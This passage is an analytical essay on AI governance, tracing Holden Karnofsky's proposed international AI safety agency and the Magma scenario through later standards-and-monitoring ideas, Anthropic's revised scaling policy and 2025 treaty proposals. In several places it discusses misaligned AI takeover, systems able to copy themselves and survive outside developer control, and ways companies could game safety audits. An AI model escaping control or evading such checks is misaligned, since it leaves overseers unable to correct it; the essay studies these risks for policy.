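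Most importantly, Karnofsky's lead is the time until a competitor *deploys* something comparable and less safe, which may be longer than the time until it *could*. If Magma's closest competitors are about as cautious as Magma, they might wait even if they are technically only a month behind. Such restraint is less useful once a developer has released a model's weights, because careless users can then run the model whatever the developer now thinks. If Magma's technical lead were shorter than six months, it would have the time Karnofsky assumes only if its rivals held back. The scenario would then be somewhat circular, since IAIA needs time to work and Magma might not have that time unless something like IAIA was already working.

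### Governments follow the advice without racing harder

IAIA relies on governments to act on its warnings rather than rush to deploy AI before their rivals. Karnofsky describes governments as having to balance preventing dangerous deployments at home against heading off the threat from other countries. The long-standing relationships he recommends should help, but governments would still have an incentive to deploy first.

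Belfield examines that incentive by asking what a state could do if it had highly convincing evidence that a rival would probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years.

A major power could accept a rival's advanced AI. This avoids conflict but lets the rival decide how safe the system must be and what it is for. States have sometimes accepted such shifts in power. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power in the twentieth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons. But Belfield thinks a major power is unlikely to accept a rival's advanced AI so calmly. He cites Graham Allison's argument that 12 of 16 past challenges to a dominant power ended in war.

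The state could use or threaten coercion, starting with sanctions on chips, cloud computing or finance and moving on to sabotage or military strikes. It can do this without anyone's consent, but Belfield expects many such measures to delay a determined rival rather than stop it, and each failure creates pressure to escalate. His example is Iran's nuclear programme. Another drawback has emerged since he wrote. After the bombing of 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, so an agency that called for force could lose the ability to monitor the project it wanted to stop.

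The remaining option is an agreement before deployment. Under the main terms of Belfield's version, nobody deploys a system until they can prove that it is aligned, and the states agree on some of the purposes they will use it for. Medical research and clean energy would be relatively easy to agree on, whereas research in fundamental physics could also lead to weapons. He calls this negotiation a "short reflection", in contrast to the "long reflection" in which some philosophers want humanity to consider its values once it is safe from catastrophe.

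Each side would need to believe the other was keeping its word. Belfield suggests advance notice of large training runs, access to training data, or hardware that requires permission from both states before a computation can start. He is not sure that any of this would be enough, and calls for more research. He argues for an agreement mainly because the alternatives look worse. His argument also relies on simplifications that he does not find the most plausible, such as a sudden jump to a single powerful system, and it assumes each state knows what its rival is doing. IAIA could supply some of that knowledge, but both governments would still have to be willing to sign the agreement.

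Governments' responses to warnings so far give reason for both hope and doubt. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. But Britain wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids burdening British companies alone, but if every country waited, none would act first. Neither government has yet had to decide whether to give up a decisive advantage on an agency's advice, which is the case that matters most for IAIA.

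#### The odds for Magma

Lifland and Siegmann also estimated the chance that Magma avoids an AI-caused existential catastrophe, given the nearcast's conditions. Lifland put it at 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 50, and Siegmann at 56 per cent, with a range of 42 to 78. The ranges show where they thought their estimates might end up after a few more months of full-time thought.

Lifland reached 25 per cent by adding the probabilities of four ways to align an AI that could safely be given control of the future. Unforeseen theoretical insights contribute 10 percentage points and three known research directions contribute 5 each. Siegmann started with a 10 to 60 per cent chance that AI would follow its developers' intentions without much special effort. If it did not, Siegmann gave Magma a 50 per cent chance of having useful AI assistants, with a 50 to 90 per cent chance of success if it had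 them and 10 per cent if it did not. The midpoints of these ranges give about 61 per cent, close to the 56 per cent from Siegmann's full model.

Lifland and Siegmann estimate Magma's chance of success and do not estimate how much an agency would change it. They were responding mainly to Karnofsky's post on alignment, which does not mention IAIA by name. But if Magma, a careful company with months to spare, still has a 44 to 75 per cent chance of failing, then getting its competitors to act the same way would leave the world in great danger. IAIA would have to be able to stop companies, including Magma, from deploying.

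## Later proposals: standards and monitoring, treaties and a halt

An agency that could stop AI companies would need more power than the weaker versions of IAIA have, and Karnofsky did not go on to design one. *Racing through a minefield*, the popular version of his analysis, mentions neither IAIA nor Magma. In it, he hopes that cautious actors will always have enough combined power to contain the incautious ones. They could stop misaligned AI from being deployed, or keep it from causing a catastrophe after deployment.

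### From tests to treaties

In this version, states take over the work of finding dangerous AI projects and stopping them. Karnofsky calls this global monitoring and imagines it developing in steps:

1. Researchers develop reasonable tests of whether an AI system might be dangerous.
2. The leading AI companies promise not to build or deploy a system that the tests show to be dangerous.
3. Newer companies feel pressure to make the same promise, because refusing puts off employees and investors.
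4. Governments write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.
5. Governments look for dangerous projects, including projects in other countries, and stop them.

Karnofsky's example of a company's promise is Google's 2018 statement that it would not design AI for weapons. He thought people inside a company would find such a commitment hard to break even if they wanted to. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, so the early steps may be easier to reverse than he expected.

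Karnofsky modelled the last step on how the United States already looks for signs of foreign nuclear weapons programmes without asking permission, and might respond with sanctions or the drastic measures he had considered for IAIA. Governments could treat an AI project the same way if the project used a huge amount of computing power and had not volunteered information about its safety practices. He saw this as one of the main hopes if dangerous AI seemed imminent, although governments might have to act on limited information.

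This path does not require creating a trusted agency from nothing, which removes one of the main difficulties with IAIA. But it also gives up IAIA's neutrality. If the United States spied on a Chinese AI project and then threatened its owners, China would have little reason to believe the motive was safety.

Voluntary promises alone would probably not be enough. Karnofsky expected the situation to be nerve-wracking even if making a powerful system safe took only about 10 per cent more effort, because so many developers could decide to skip the extra work.

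### Success without dignity

By 2023, Karnofsky was describing the outside body as a "standards-and-monitoring organization". He had written two stories in which the world avoids an AI catastrophe, one with a fairly gradual transition to powerful AI and one with a more abrupt one. Both rely on a leading AI lab and such a body making many good choices. The lab and the body look like Magma and IAIA under more general names, though the new name for IAIA suggests a narrower job. Setting tests and checking that developers respect them does not obviously include brokering company mergers or a settlement between great powers, both of which Karnofsky had considered for IAIA.

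Karnofsky then argued that the world might avoid an AI takeover even without such good conduct. He put the chance above 10 per cent even if the fields studying misaligned AI hardly grew and made no very surprising discoveries. He called this "success without dignity", in reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written of "death with dignity" because he thought humanity was almost certain to lose.

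The argument begins with AI of roughly human ability. Karnofsky thought that aligning such systems might turn out to be easy, though it might also be fiendishly hard. If it is easy, aligned systems could soon greatly outnumber misaligned ones and do an enormous amount of research. Any of three results might then be enough:

- a cheap way to align AI that keeps working as systems become more powerful
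- a demonstration of danger so convincing that policymakers set up a strict regime of standards and monitoring
- some other decisive change, such as AI becoming so good at repairing security holes that defenders gain the advantage over attackers.

Only the demonstration of danger leads to anything like IAIA. Karnofsky compared society's likely response to a bed net that is full of holes but may still keep someone from catching malaria.

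Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might race past human ability before anyone could use human-level systems for safety research. Even human-level AI might be hard to build without giving it dangerous ambitions. A few misaligned systems might also be able to cause a catastrophe despite being heavily outnumbered. He thought each objection was less than 50 per cent likely to be right, but that together they could still be formidable. If, for illustration, each had a 40 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. That is consistent with his claim of more than 10 per cent, but it is hardly reassuring, and he said he did not want anyone to relax.

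An agency is less critical in this argument than in the Magma scenario, where much depends on IAIA. Standards and monitoring are one of several things that improve the odds, and even a poor version is worth having.

### A conditional limit

Later in 2023, in a playbook for avoiding catastrophe, Karnofsky worked out what a poor version might look like. He preferred "playbook" to "plan" because a plan suggests that several things must all go right to avoid failure. The playbook has four parts, each of which could help even if the others went badly: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security.

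The modest version of standards and monitoring is voluntary. Under the standard, if an AI system seems able to copy itself and survive on its own outside the company's control, the company may not deploy it, or train a much larger one, without strong assurances about security and alignment. Reputable outsiders try to break into the company's computers, and the company publishes its reasons for believing that the system is aligned and invites comments. A company that abandons the standard only has to disclose that it has done so. Karnofsky accepted that companies could game such a standard, for instance by choosing a lenient auditor, but thought it would still push them to move more carefully and spend more on alignment.

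In the ambitious version, the voluntary scheme trains auditors and test designers. When governments decide to regulate AI, they hire these people and copy their methods. Auditors with government backing might have wide discretion to declare a system unsafe, which is close to the flexible judgement Karnofsky wanted from IAIA. The United States or other governments would then enforce the standards abroad, without a treaty if necessary.

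Karnofsky expected the pressure on companies to spread as it had in campaigns for farm animals, where a few early pledges led to many more. He returned to the comparison in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy had persuaded companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and he thought perhaps half or more of the pledges had been kept. That is a great improvement for hens but less reassuring for AI, because a single company that breaks its promise could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky's stated aim, however, was to improve the situation, not to make it good.

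A commenter on the playbook complained that it neglected ways to slow the race between AI companies. Karnofsky replied that standards and monitoring were the main way he saw to slow it. He did not think an unconditional clampdown on AI development was feasible, so he focused on a conditional one, under which development stops unless developers can show that it is safe.

The commenter agreed that this was the best form of slowdown but doubted AI companies would support it, because they wanted to continue until tests showed danger, whereas most industries have to show their products are safe first. A careful company also needs investors, who may not want to hear that everyone should slow down. The commenter guessed that competition from Anthropic, an AI company founded by people worried about safety, had already brought transformative AI forward by three to five months. Karnofsky thought the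 commenter was confusing product release dates with the pace of the underlying technology. But he said the same worry had made him more negative about careful AI companies in mid-2022, before ChatGPT set off a rush of investment anyway.

The proposals disagree about who has to prove what, and Karnofsky's voluntary standard combines both approaches. A company can proceed freely until a test finds a dangerous ability, and must then make the case for safety. If nobody knows how to make that case, a conditional limit becomes a halt in practice.

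### Is the race a coordination failure?

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and advises it on the risks of advanced AI. His wife is the company's president and a co-founder. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky said he did not care much about money but that nobody should take his word for it. His later views deserve attention because he knows the industry well, but they also tend to favour his employer's position.

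Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that coordination failure, a common description of the AI race, explains almost nothing about the problem. In a coordination failure, every company would rather go slowly but hurries because it expects the others to hurry. In his view, too many people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shared his fears refused to work on making AI more capable, he expected only a slight slowdown.

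Wiblin suggested that the usual view might have been truer around 2019 to 2021, when there were few leading companies and their heads were more worried. Karnofsky agreed in part, though he doubted that a slowdown then would have been large or that people would have made much use of the time. Wiblin also said that some leaders may be more afraid than they admit. Karnofsky said he would be astonished if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the various people working on AI in China.

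If he is right, the nonprofit version of IAIA looks weaker and the version with legal powers looks more necessary. Karnofsky still thought government policy would have to play an important part in getting the risk down to a low level. He said that if everyone agreed with him, the world would probably pause AI development and require a strong safety case before going further.

He had become less hopeful about getting such a policy. In 2023, prominent scientists and company heads had warned of extinction and Britain had held an international summit, but even moderate proposals for regulation had since met fierce hostility. Asked to rate humanity's handling of AI from 0 to 10, he said it was probably close to 0. However, he was more hopeful about the technology, because researchers had been able to spend more than two years studying AI systems of interesting but limited ability. 80,000 Hours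 summarises his view as a roughly 50% chance that things go well even if humanity remains reckless.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company promises are an early step on the path Karnofsky set out in 2022. In 2023, he worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to design the best-known kind, called responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy says in advance what protections it will need once its AI can do certain things. If its AI could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to make it hard for users to get around the safeguards. If it could not provide the protections, it would pause.

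Karnofsky says he and METR never expected companies to pause alone for long. METR's original proposal let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead, as long as it was open about the danger and pressed governments to act. The main aims were to make companies work harder on safety and to try out rules that regulators could later adopt.

Many people nevertheless came to read Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop regardless of what anyone else did. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful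 developer would lose its influence. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen.

Some conditional commitments remain. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
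- There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind. Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The first situation closely resembles Magma's, and the policy would make Anthropic use its lead for safety, roughly as Karnofsky wanted Magma to. But with no IAIA to check, Anthropic itself would judge how far ahead it was and whether its safety argument was strong enough. Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April, and it also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

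According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Karnofsky led the development of the new policy. He had pushed for the change for about a year. He thought the old policy would soon require Anthropic to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, which it could not do in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore felt pressure to conclude that a model had not reached the relevant level of ability. Karnofsky did not think their judgements had been unreasonable, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

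He also described a large grey zone in which a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He thought a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but did not trust himself to specify them in advance.

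The grey zone would be a problem for IAIA too. The agency might be unable to act for years if it had to prove danger first. Requiring developers to prove safety instead would let it act immediately, but governments would then have to support a halt on evidence that many people found unconvincing.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, criticises Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Karnofsky's argument that a lone pause might achieve little is plausible, but every company can use it. Wiblin raised this in the 80,000 Hours interview, asking why the companies could not all stop if each was going ahead only because of the others. Karnofsky agreed that this should be solvable, unless a few companies refused.

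Anthropic, which gave up its promise to pause alone, now proposes something much like IAIA, the agency Karnofsky imagined in 2022. It says the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which must make a case for safety and which cases are good enough. Until then, independent bodies might do this by voluntary agreement. Anthropic does not say who should create such an agency.

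### Treaties and a halt

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* keeps Magma but gives advice only to the developer. Magma's tasks include making the world more resistant to unsafe AI, and no agency appears as a second main actor. Two treaty proposals from 2025 focus instead on the outside authority.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Any developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would come under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the developer is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable, a power that Britain's institute lacks.

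Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until development can continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using existing safe systems. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit the leading models of the time had already far exceeded. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

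| Proposal | What triggers action | Who verifies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA | The agency judges a project dangerous | The agency, with access by consent or by law | Mainly governments, on the agency's advice |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Large training runs trigger audits, and unacceptable risk triggers a pause | Auditors, overseen by a network of AI safety institutes | The institutes order a pause, which governments would presumably have to back |
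| Scher and colleagues | Training above a fixed size, or banned research | The coalition, by tracking AI chips and checking their use | The governments in the coalition |

A fixed limit avoids the grey zone, because inspectors can count chips and estimate the size of a training run without agreeing on how dangerous the result would be. But it also stops large systems that would have been safe, and it may fail to stop small dangerous ones, since better methods let developers achieve more with the same computing power. This is one reason to restrict research as well, but research is much harder to monitor than data centres. Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

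The conditional treaty is closer to what Karnofsky prefers and would probably have fewer downsides if AI proved easy to align. But the institutes would have to decide what risk is unacceptable, using the same incomplete evidence that troubled Anthropic. They would also need to resist governments that did not want their own companies to stop.

Karnofsky doubts that the world would accept an unconditional limit, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. He also believes that many companies want to race, but this does not rule out a treaty, because a government can compel a company that does not believe in the risk. A treaty needs the agreement of the main governments, which may be caught in a coordination failure even if the companies are not.
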